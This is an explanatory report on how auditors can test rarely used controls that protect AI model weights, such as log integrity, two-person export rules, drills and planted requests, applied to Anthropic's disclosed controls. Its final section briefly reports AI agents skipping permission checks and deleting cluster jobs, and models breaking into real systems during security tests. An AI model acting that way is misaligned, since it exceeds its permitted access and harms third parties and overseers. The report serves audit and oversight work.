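An administrator who can read the weights may also be able to delete log entries. After a theft, that person could delete the record before the auditor arrives, and the matching would show no discrepancy. The PCAOB warns that collusion or improper override by management can defeat a company's controls. Reading more of the same logs does not help, because more evidence cannot make up for poor quality.

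The usual safeguard against administrators altering logs is to send each entry within seconds to a second system, which a different team runs and the first system's administrators cannot change. An administrator who wanted to erase the record of a theft would then need an accomplice. At a small developer, where one person may have access to everything, an outside company could hold the second copy.

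FedRAMP, the US government program that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, similarly calls for "centralized, tamper-resistant logging of events, activities, and changes" in its *Key Security Indicators* (2026). Another indicator, optional in some cases, limits log access to people who need it at the time.

Developers can also make logs tamper-evident with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint that the software calculates from the previous entry. If an administrator alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The administrator could recalculate them all, so someone else has to keep a copy of a recent one. If the developer sends the auditor the latest fingerprint every midnight, an administrator who copies the weights at 2 p.m. has ten hours to rewrite that day's log. Sending it every minute would leave at most a minute.

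Neither method helps if the system never recorded the event. An administrator might turn logging off for 20 minutes, copy the weights, and turn logging back on. The auditor should therefore examine changes to the logging settings and look for periods with no log entries. At a large developer, serving systems load the weights throughout the day, so several hours with no recorded reads would suggest that logging had stopped.

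Suppose the auditor discovers that administrators could edit the logs until June. The auditor can't conclude from those logs that every access in the first half of the year had approval, and would need records that the administrators could not edit, such as the cloud provider's. Without them, the auditor has to consider whether the remaining evidence is enough for a clean opinion.

### Testing an automated control once

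Software applies the same rule until something changes, while people may sometimes forget to follow a procedure. Auditors therefore often test an automated control once and then examine its change history, instead of testing many uses.

The PCAOB allows financial auditors to rely on an earlier year's test of an automated control, a method it calls benchmarking. The company must have effective controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations, and the auditor must keep testing those controls. The auditor must also verify that the automated control has not changed since the last test.

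An unchanged program can start giving wrong results if the data it relies on changes. In the PCAOB's example, software that calculates interest relies on a table of rates. A two-approval rule relies on a list of approvers in the same way. If an engineer adds a second account of their own to the list, they can supply both approvals even though the rule's code hasn't changed. The change history therefore has to cover the list as well as the code.

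The consulting firm Protiviti (2022) described three years as a generally appropriate interval between full tests, but noted that auditors typically cannot use benchmarking in high-risk areas. The PCAOB also lists the consequences of an error among the factors that determine when to retest. Since a developer cannot recover stolen weights, and a Type II opinion covers a stated period, the auditor should test an export rule at least once in every period. The auditor can do this with little effort by attempting an export with only one approval.

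A single test can't show what people did throughout the year. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) warns customers about the "test of one" fallacy, in which an auditor inspects one security alert and concludes that monitoring worked. The alert proves that the tool was in use, but staff may have ignored every other alert that year. KPMG also notes that engineers can turn some protections off and on again. If someone suspended the two-approval rule for half an hour in June, tests in January and December would both pass. The change history should show when the rule was turned off and on, provided the person who made those changes could not edit the history.

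This approach works fairly well for automatic key rotation, which FedRAMP includes among its indicators. The auditor can inspect the schedule, examine the record of one rotation, compare the keys' creation dates and confirm that nobody changed the schedule. If an annual rotation falls outside a three-month audit period, the auditor can still establish that the schedule was active, but the report should disclose that no rotation took place.

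A new key doesn't necessarily protect old files. Many key services use the new key only for new data and keep the old key so that existing files remain readable. If someone stole the old key, the existing weight files stay at risk until staff encrypt them again with the new key. The auditor should check which key protects each file. An automatic rotation schedule also provides no evidence about emergency rotations or root keys that custodians replace by hand.

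### Turning a rare event into a standing condition

The control "Two officers approve every export" leaves evidence only when the developer exports weights. If the developer rewrites it as "No one can export weights without two approvals," it describes a setting that software can check every hour, or 8,760 times a year. Those checks give the auditor something to test even in a year without exports. Developers can rewrite parts of other rarely used controls in the same way.

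| Rare event | Condition that software can check | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Export | No account can export weights with fewer than two approvals | Whether the officers assessed the destination properly |
| Privileged access | No person has permanent access, and every grant has an expiry time | Whether the engineer really needed the files |
| Break-glass access | The alarm on the emergency account is active | Whether anyone reviews the session carefully |
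| Root key rotation | No root key is older than the policy allows | How quickly staff can replace a stolen key |
| Response to a suspected theft | Logs and alerts reach the security team | Whether the team recognizes a theft and stops it |

The 8,760 clean checks measure one setting repeatedly, so it would be wrong to treat them as 8,760 clean exports and calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on the deviation rate for exports.

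Each check also covers only the moment it runs. The next table shows the chance that checks at regular intervals would catch someone turning the rule off at a random time.

| Time between checks | Rule off for 10 minutes | Rule off for 1 hour | Rule off for 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 0.7% | 4% | 100% |
| 3 days | 0.2% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.6% | 14% |

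An employee who knows the timetable can avoid all the checks by acting between them. The developer can close most of this gap by running a check whenever anyone changes the setting and keeping the change history out of that employee's reach.

Even a setting that never lapses doesn't ensure that approvers review requests carefully. Two officers might approve an export to a poorly protected site because each assumes the other has checked it. If a thief uses both officers' stolen credentials to approve an export, the software will count two valid approvals.

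The setting also controls only one route to the weights, and would not stop an administrator from copying a backup. KPMG gives a similar example of a tool that confirms encryption is on for every database it monitors, but nobody has checked that it monitors all the relevant ones. A developer's auditor needs a list of every copy of the weights and every way to reach them. FedRAMP expects cloud providers to generate inventories automatically from authoritative sources, which would help, but such an inventory could still omit an unregistered copy on someone's workstation.

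A year without a known theft does not fill these gaps, since the PCAOB does not let auditors infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

### Continuous checking in FedRAMP 20x

The main public example of continuous checking is 20x, the newer of FedRAMP's two types of certification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that the current rules took effect on July 4, 2026, for new 20x certifications. FedRAMP will stop accepting new certifications of the older type, Rev5, on June 11, 2027. When FedRAMP first proposed continuous checking, it argued that changing a system and then waiting for a future audit to review the change takes too long and costs too much.

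Cloud providers apply for a class from A to D, and the requirements generally become stricter with each class. Providers must address Key Security Indicators, which are short descriptions of security outcomes. FedRAMP (2026) sets the number of automated checks for each indicator and how long a history providers must supply. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets how often providers must check their machines and software.

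| Requirement for 20x | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks for each indicator | 1, recommended | At least 2 | At least 4 |
| History of results | Recommended | At least 6 months | At least 18 months |
| Longest time between checks of machines and software | 7 days | 3 days | None listed in this rule |
| Independent assessment | Every year | Every year | Every year |

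FedRAMP's rules on how often to check become mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. For resources that are not machine-based, the interval is three months. At Class C, a check every three days would have about a 1.4% chance of catching a one-hour lapse in a control over weight exports, so a developer would need to check much more often than FedRAMP requires.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also separates checking that a safeguard exists from checking that it works. With a firewall, for example, the provider first confirms that the rules for blocking traffic are in place, then shows that the firewall is blocking traffic. Independent assessors must examine the safeguards at a technical level, including the code where appropriate, and not just review documents or screenshots. Sampling is still allowed, but FedRAMP notes that many services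 with effective automation don't need it. A developer could run both checks on exports by reading the two-approval setting and then having software try to export a dummy file with only one approval.

Some indicators, such as the one on executive support for the provider's security goals, are hard to automate. Software can count the meetings at which executives discussed security, but it can't measure how seriously they took it. A Class C provider still needs at least two automated checks for this indicator.

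A provider can base a Class A certification on a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months. The provider must also explain how it addresses seven of the indicators, and FedRAMP warns that just writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful".

Customers could learn only a limited amount about the security of a developer's weights from its FedRAMP certification. FedRAMP's indicators apply to cloud services in general, and the certified service may not include the systems the developer uses to train its models. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to confirm that any outside assessment covers both the developer's training environments and its deployment systems.

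### Tying weights to approved hardware

Logs can reveal that someone copied the weights, but they can't stop a thief from using the copy. Hardware-bound custody is meant to make copies useless on any machine the developer has not approved. The weights stay encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to hardware that can provide proof, called attestation, of its identity and the software it is running.

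In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard of this kind, the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for weights that leave the developer's own servers, for example when a customer insists on running a model on its own infrastructure. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the process:

1. The program that will run the model asks a key broker for a challenge that works only once.
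2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the developer requires it, produce evidence that ties the challenge to the running program and to a temporary key for that launch.
3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker locks the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise, it releases no key.

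Key-release records could give an auditor a much better population to test. Encrypted copies of the weights might exist in many places, but every launch of the model would require a key release, and the broker could log each one. The auditor could then match the releases to approved sites. This method is less useful against the developer's own staff, who may be able to reach the weights before anyone encrypts them for export.

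There is little public evidence so far that the standard works in practice. OPAQUE said it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates, and none cryptographically verifies a graphics chip. A SOC 2 auditor could use a passing result as evidence of the control's design, but would need results from the developer's actual hardware to judge whether the control operates effectively.

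Some limits would remain even with better testing. A valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an approved chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips. The developer can later withdraw a customer's access, but this would not recover weights already copied in decrypted form.

### When auditors accept automated evidence too easily

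Many companies now prepare for SOC 2 with software that connects to their cloud accounts, monitors their settings and collects evidence. *Promises of 'Fast and Easy' Threaten SOC Credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reports that dozens of vendors offer these tools and that some promise compliance in weeks or even hours. The article also credits these tools with letting auditors pull data directly from a client's systems instead of accepting screenshots and spreadsheets. If auditors obtained a list of weight-access events this way, the developer's staff would have less opportunity to leave something out.

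Carl Mayes, AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality, told Journal of Accountancy in May that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". A peer reviewer who reads only one audit file may not notice this, because a stock set of tests can look reasonable on its own. AICPA therefore suggested that reviewers who see an elevated risk compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners at the firm.

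Business ties with a software vendor can make an auditor less willing to question its tool. The April *Journal of Accountancy* article *SOC engagements* lists contracts in which the vendor sets the audit fee or the deadline, or charges the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who gets most new clients through one vendor also has a financial reason not to criticize its software. If safeguards can't deal with such a threat, AICPA's ethics rules require the auditor to give up the arrangement or the engagement.

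KPMG argues that automated tools may confirm that a control exists without showing that it addresses the company's particular risks. KPMG has a commercial interest in making this argument because it competes with firms that offer faster and cheaper audits, but the argument applies well to model weights. A developer could pass a standard check that all its storage is encrypted while nobody monitors the list of people who can approve an export.

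An auditor can guard against this by testing the checks. An engineer turns off the two-approval rule on a test copy of the export system, and the auditor sees whether the check fails and sends an alert. The auditor can also compare the systems the tool monitors with the developer's inventory of weight copies, and read the history of failed checks. If a check failed for six hours in June, the auditor should find out who received the alert and what they did. A check might fail once a year or never at a well-run developer, so the response to a failure is another control the auditor will rarely see in use.

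## What drills and planted tests add

If a developer had no theft to respond to and no reason to use its emergency account during the audit period, it can stage either event as an exercise. The exercise can show whether staff can find the right credentials, reach each other at night and carry out the plan. In a SOC 2 examination, however, it usually counts only as evidence that the company tests its plan, so the response to real incidents remains untested.

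An improper access request planted among real ones is closer to a real use of the control, because the officer reviewing it doesn't know it is a test.

### Six ways to stage an event

In a complete response, someone detects the problem, decides what to do, carries out the decision and returns the systems to normal. Most exercises cover only some of these steps. The table lists six types of exercise, roughly from least to most realistic.

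| Exercise | Detection | Decision | Execution | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | No | In conversation only | No | In conversation only |
| Technical rehearsal | No | No | One step, such as replacing a test key | If staff restore a system |
| Announced drill | Barely, since staff expect the alert | Yes | Yes | If the drill continues that long |
| Unannounced drill | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the drill continues that long |
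| Planted improper request | Yes | Yes | Only the refusal and any report | No |
| Independent attack test | Yes, if the defenders don't know about it | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

A discussion exercise is often called a tabletop. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise*, a university course page, describes a facilitator who presents a scenario and asks participants about their roles and decisions, without using any equipment. UK Government's *Exercising Good Practice Annexes* notes that these exercises take hours instead of days and need relatively little preparation. A discussion might reveal that two managers each think the other has the authority to shut down the export system, but not that the shutdown command has stopped working.

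In a technical rehearsal, by contrast, engineers who restore a backup or replace a test key will discover broken equipment, but they learn nothing about how managers would behave with incomplete information.

Drills involve people as well as equipment. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, explains that operations-based exercises, which include drills, require an actual reaction, such as contacting people or mobilizing equipment. In an announced drill, an engineer might open the break-glass account at 10 a.m. on Tuesday after checking the password on Monday. An unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a holiday is a better test of whether the alert reaches anyone. A few people still have to know about the drill in advance so they can stop staff from shutting down a service that customers depend on.

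The security team might plant an improper request by having a colleague ask to send a copy of the weights to an unapproved site. The request goes into the normal queue, and the system substitutes a dummy file so that a mistaken approval does no harm.

In an independent attack test, outside specialists try, with permission and within agreed limits, to reach the weights or a dummy file stored the same way. They may find a route that nobody thought to include in a scenario, such as a forgotten backup. A successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the controls work, because the testers may have had only two weeks and instructions to leave some systems alone.

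### Whether an exercise counts as the control operating

The AICPA's points of focus for CC7.5, the criterion on recovering from incidents, include periodic testing of the recovery plan. According to the wording reproduced in Cloudaware's *CC7.5-6 Implements Incident Recovery Plan Testing*, the scenarios should reflect the likelihood and size of threats and allow for the absence of key staff. Testers should consider which system components could impair availability, and the company should revise its plans after the test. The emphasis on availability suits outages better than thefts, so a developer could practice restoring service every year without ever practicing its response to a theft.

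The developer doesn't have to address this point of focus. *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that users of the criteria need not assess whether a company addresses each point of focus. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) explains that AICPA's 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria.

If the developer's description includes the control "we test the incident response plan every year", an exercise counts as an instance of that control operating, but not as a response to an incident. Strike Graph gives the example of a company that has rehearsed its breach procedures but has no sample to give the auditor because it has never had a breach. A blog post by the software vendor Exigence, *What IR evidence do SOC 2 Type II auditors actually ask for*, lists exercise records and records of real incidents as separate evidence, and minware's auditor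 also treated them separately.

Keeping drills and real incidents in separate populations prevents a company from improving its results by holding easy exercises. If a developer handled its only real incident badly and then held nine successful drills, combining them would lower the deviation rate from 100% to 10%.

If nobody could open the emergency account in a drill, the auditor has reason to doubt that the procedure could work as designed, and should find out how long the account had been unusable. The failed drill is not a deviation in the handling of real emergencies, because there were none.

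Some exercises trigger part of the real control. If an engineer opens the real break-glass account in a drill, the alarm should sound and a reviewer should examine the session, just as in an emergency. Whether the auditor can count the drill as an instance of the control operating depends on how the control is worded and how much of the real procedure took place.

| Staged event | What operated | What remains untested |
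|---|---|---|
| Discussion of a weight theft | The yearly test of the plan | The response to a real theft |
| Use of the real break-glass account in a drill | The alarm and the later review | The judgment that an emergency justified the access |
| Replacement of the live root key under the emergency procedure | The replacement itself | Recognizing that someone had obtained the old key |
| Improper export request in the normal queue | The officers' review | The approved transfer and its encryption |

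The last three could reasonably count as uses of the controls in the second column if the auditor's report discloses that the company staged them. Officers who review an unmarked request are doing what the control requires, and the root key exercise leaves the developer with a new root key.

### How often to test something that sits idle

Engineers have a standard way to decide how often to test standby safety equipment, such as an emergency generator. A generator can break while idle, and nobody will know until someone tries to start it. Engineers therefore want to know what share of the time it is broken without anyone noticing.

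Suppose hidden failures occur at an average rate of *r* a year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs any failure. The chance of a failure between two tests is about *rT*. The failure is about equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so on average the generator stays broken for half of it. The average unavailability, meaning the share of time that the generator would not work if needed, is therefore:

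U ≈ *rT*/2

This approximation works well when *rT* is small. The exact formula is 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*), which gives 4.8% where the approximation gives 5%.

A break-glass procedure can also fail while idle. The credentials may expire, or the alarm may go to the inbox of someone who has left. If such a failure happens once in ten years on average, *r* is 0.1.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Unavailability just before a test |
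|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 months | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 5% | 10% |

If the developer has an emergency every two years on average, its procedure would be broken during an emergency about once every 40 years with yearly tests, or about once every 160 years with quarterly tests.

These figures depend on *r*, which a developer is unlikely to know. Even if a procedure passes five yearly tests in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 a year, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the procedure would be broken about a quarter of the time, even with yearly tests.

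The formula also assumes that every test finds every failure. Suppose the yearly drill can detect only half the types of failure, because staff always hold it during office hours and so never find out that the night contact has changed numbers. With *r* still at 0.1, there is about a 22% chance that after five years the control has at least one failure the drill can't detect, and holding the same drill every month would not reduce that chance.

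If a drill reveals that a deputy has no smartcard and the company takes six months to supply one, the procedure stays broken for another six months. With yearly tests, a six-month repair time raises average unavailability from 5% to about 10%.

Procedures are also more likely to break at certain times, such as when the company changes its storage system or an approving officer leaves. Testing soon after each change would probably find more failures than running the same number of tests at fixed intervals. An attacker may also time an attack for when a procedure is broken, so the average failure rate over the year can understate the danger.

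Unlike generators, people prepare for a test, learn from it and then gradually forget, so they probably perform better in a drill than they would 11 months later. Tests can also cause failures, for example if an engineer silences an alarm for a drill and forgets to turn it back on. Quarterly drills therefore may not bring the fourfold improvement that the formula predicts, but they are still likely to find dead credentials and outdated contact lists sooner.

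### Why reviewers may miss a rare bad request

An officer who reviews 400 access requests a year might see only one that is improper. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for rare targets.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like the images airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people give up each search sooner after many displays with no target.

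Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 17 other objects. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. With corrections allowed, the remaining rise from 4% to 10% was not statistically significant, though a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real effect.

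Other researchers have found that people also miss rare targets in more realistic tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments with driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. One bad request in 400 is 0.25%, which is between those two frequencies.

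The evidence from medicine on whether rarity causes misses is mixed. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers estimated that rarity might explain about half the cancers missed in screening. But Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy.

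Feedback may explain some of the differences. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of displays had a target. People who were told after each answer whether they were right missed more of the targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, people showed no reliable increase in misses when targets were rare, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people who get no feedback may suspect they are missing targets. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, but they told people in advance how rare the tools would be, which may have had the same effect as feedback.

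An approving officer rarely learns that an approval was a mistake, and Cox's results suggest that this should help. But the officer probably believes that illegitimate requests are rare, much as Fleck and Mitroff's participants knew that tools were rare.

The general tendency to expect the usual answer probably carries over to officers, but a developer should not use 30% as an estimate of how many bad requests they will miss. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average, while an officer can spend ten minutes on a request and phone the person who sent it, which should reduce accidental wrong responses. But a thief will try to make an improper request look ordinary, whereas the hammers in the experiment were not disguised.

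The experiment with corrections suggests an inexpensive safeguard, which is to delay each approved export by an hour so that an officer who has second thoughts can withdraw the approval. The delay would not help an officer who never noticed the problem.

### Planting false threats

Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the x-ray image of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them frequent feedback and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners who fall below a monthly standard must attend further training.

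Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets also helps people find the real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among misshapen Ls. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and showed the students where it was.

In later experiments, the students looked for two targets, T and O. When every planted target was a T, the students got better at finding real Ts, but no better at finding Os. In the last experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. The miss rate for real targets fell from about 30% to 21% for that letter and from 33% to 30% for the other, though the second drop could easily be chance. Planting targets helped even without feedback, although feedback improved accuracy.

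If officers learn in the same way, planting only requests with an unapproved destination may do little to help them notice a colleague's stolen account or an invented reason for access. The planted requests should therefore vary and include the kinds of deception that worry the developer most.

The experiments also used far more planted targets than a developer is likely to. Becker and colleagues added one for every three to five ordinary displays. At that rate, a developer with 400 real requests a year would have to plant at least 80. Four planted requests a year would probably do little to make the officers more attentive, though they could still reveal a serious weakness.

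Four planted requests, like four real exports, are too few to measure reliably how often an officer misses bad requests. An officer who misses 30% of them still has a 24% chance of catching all four. To show with 95% confidence that the officer misses no more than 10%, the developer would need the officer to catch 29 planted requests in a row, and the result would apply only to requests like the planted ones.

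Planting targets can also make people overcautious. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in earlier experiments. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and the bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but the letters in their search task were easy to tell apart. A developer with a few exports a year can question a legitimate one without much disruption, so it should worry less about false alarms than an airport, which can't practically search every bag by hand.

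A second reviewer may work as well as planted tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether a second reader reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. A developer that requires two officers to approve exports already has a second reviewer, and planted requests can show whether both officers read the requests.

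### When staff know it is a drill

People who know a drill is coming can read the plan beforehand and stay near their phones. If they succeed, the drill shows only that they can do the job when prepared. Failure is still strong evidence of a problem, because a real emergency would probably go worse.

Keeping a drill secret helps only if staff can't recognize it. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out that some of the images planted in baggage X-rays look artificial. A drill could be just as obvious if the access request came from an unfamiliar account in the week when the security team always runs its test. Using genuine staff accounts, irregular dates and believable reasons would make it harder to spot.

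Another danger of frequent secret drills is that staff may dismiss a real attack as a test. The developer can reduce this danger by requiring the same response to every alert, and by waiting until staff have contained the incident before telling them it was a drill.

### Who chooses the scenario

Another objection is that companies design their own exercises. A security manager who knows that the team handles stolen laptops well may choose that scenario every year. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency, partly addresses this by separating planners from players, who should not receive the handbook. The players then don't know the details in advance, but both groups may still report to the same manager, who wants a good result.

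The auditor can compare the exercise scenarios with the developer's own risk assessment. If the developer ranks weight theft as its greatest risk but every exercise for three years has been about an outage, it has not tested the response that matters most. The auditor could also choose a scenario at random from a list that outside specialists have prepared. This is safer than writing the exercise, because an auditor who wrote it might later have to judge their own work.

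### Whether exercises improve real responses

A successful exercise doesn't prove that the exercise will improve the next real response. The benefit is hard to measure because serious incidents are rare, and because companies that hold many exercises probably also have larger budgets and more experienced staff, which could explain why they respond faster, if they do.

Becker and colleagues cite research on airport screening in which threat detection rates rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not. The comparison with weight security is only partial, because much of the performance data is secret and spotting a gun in an x-ray is a narrower task than stopping a theft of weights.

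A developer can collect some evidence of its own from minor incidents and false alarms. If staff assembled the response team in 15 minutes during the last drill but took two hours when a real alert arrived on a Sunday, the drill understated the response time. An auditor who finds records of both should rely on the two-hour figure.

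## Applying the tests to a frontier AI developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly described ten controls that protect its model weights, including a rule that a second employee must approve access. The description does not include the number of access requests. A customer needs that number to judge a Type II report, because 40 clean approvals are much stronger evidence than two clean uses of break-glass access.

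### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic listed the ten controls in its February 2026 risk report. They include the two-person rule, which Anthropic had already described in 2025, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, and staff with privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

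Software enforces most of these controls all the time, so an auditor could test them even in a year without exports. The storage restriction could also help the auditor find exports. Sending weights to a new site would presumably require someone to extend the perimeter, and the change history should show when that happened.

The list has no separate control for break-glass access or key rotation, but Anthropic calls the ten controls "notable", so there may be others. Anthropic also redacted some text about the two-person rule. The August edition lists the same ten controls, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A reader therefore can't tell whether the two-person rule has exceptions.

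Anthropic designed these protections to stop most criminals and corporate spies. It excludes from this goal state attackers and "sophisticated insiders", a term that covers anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. That seems to include everyone whose requests the two-person rule governs. A year of clean approvals would show that these people followed the rule, but Anthropic does not claim its controls would stop one of them from stealing the weights.

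Some people outside Anthropic may also have access to the weights. In February, Anthropic's best model ran on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own service. The blog post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that "insiders" in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, does not include those companies' employees. Whether or not that is right, an auditor should not expect Anthropic's approval records to show what a cloud provider's engineers did. Anthropic also offers versions of Claude on Amazon's secret and top secret government clouds, where an auditor without a security clearance probably couldn't examine the system that received a copy of the weights.

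### What outsiders have examined

Anthropic and OpenAI both list their security certifications on web pages called trust centers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites the two pages as examples of how developers disclose certifications such as SOC 2. To find out whether the auditor examined the systems that hold the weights, a customer has to read the system description in the full report, because a SOC 2 badge does not include this information.

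Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also reports the company's certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard covers the company's management system, so the certificate gives little information about any particular export.

Researchers at the nonprofit METR have reviewed some of Anthropic's safety claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report as evidence, so the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's arguments made sense but not whether its staff had followed a procedure. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

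METR has also run an exercise closer to an audit test, in which one of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. The same approach would work on the controls over weight access.

METR may soon be able to see much more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. METR will publish risk assessments, which could draw on weight-access records. Unlike a Type II examination, however, a risk assessment does not have to test each control over a set period.

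### How a count can be wrong

Anthropic's published counts of other rare events show how much a count depends on the search that produced it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period and models those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that there were no other incidents.

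By September there was a fourth incident. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes a much larger search that found four tests in which models had reached the open internet. None of these incidents involved access to weights, but an auditor should ask Casar's questions about any list of exports.

A log can also be empty because someone turned it off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran a service for outside contractors without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of requests they would have flagged. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in that period, and the log would have shown no flagged requests from them. When Anthropic later examined the conversations it had kept, a new filter flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and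 Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

If one setting controlled both the export rule and the export log, an auditor could see an empty log even if exports had occurred. The auditor can check for this by having an engineer turn the rule off on a test system and send out a dummy file. If the file doesn't appear in the log, an empty log is not evidence that there were no exports.

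AI agents make it harder to obtain a complete list of weight-access events. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs on the cluster. Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Copying weights deletes nothing, so Anthropic would not have discovered an agent this way if it had only copied weights. Access by an agent that a person started counts as a weight-access event, and the auditor should ask whether the logs identify both the agent and the person.

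Response times can also be misleading. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models they weren't supposed to, including one of its most capable. Anthropic cut off this access within 90 minutes of finding out. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the warning came from outside the company and that the access had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. An auditor could use the incident as evidence that staff respond quickly to a warning, but also that they did not notice the problem themselves.

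### What recent proposals ask for

Several recent proposals and commitments would increase outside scrutiny of AI developers. They mainly cover who should audit, how often, and with how much access, and offer little guidance on how an auditor should test two break-glass sessions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they can rule out any significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

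These levels fit the problem of finding unrecorded exports well. An auditor at level 1 might accept the developer's list of six exports, while one at level 4 would have to establish that the developer had not hidden a seventh. The executive summary sets no minimum number of events to test, but two of its recommendations would help with rare ones:

- Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as system settings. This would suit a two-person rule that software enforces.
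- They want audit conclusions to state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A clean result for exports could then expire when the developer replaces its export system.

They also recommend reviews after serious incidents, which would produce no evidence in a year without one.

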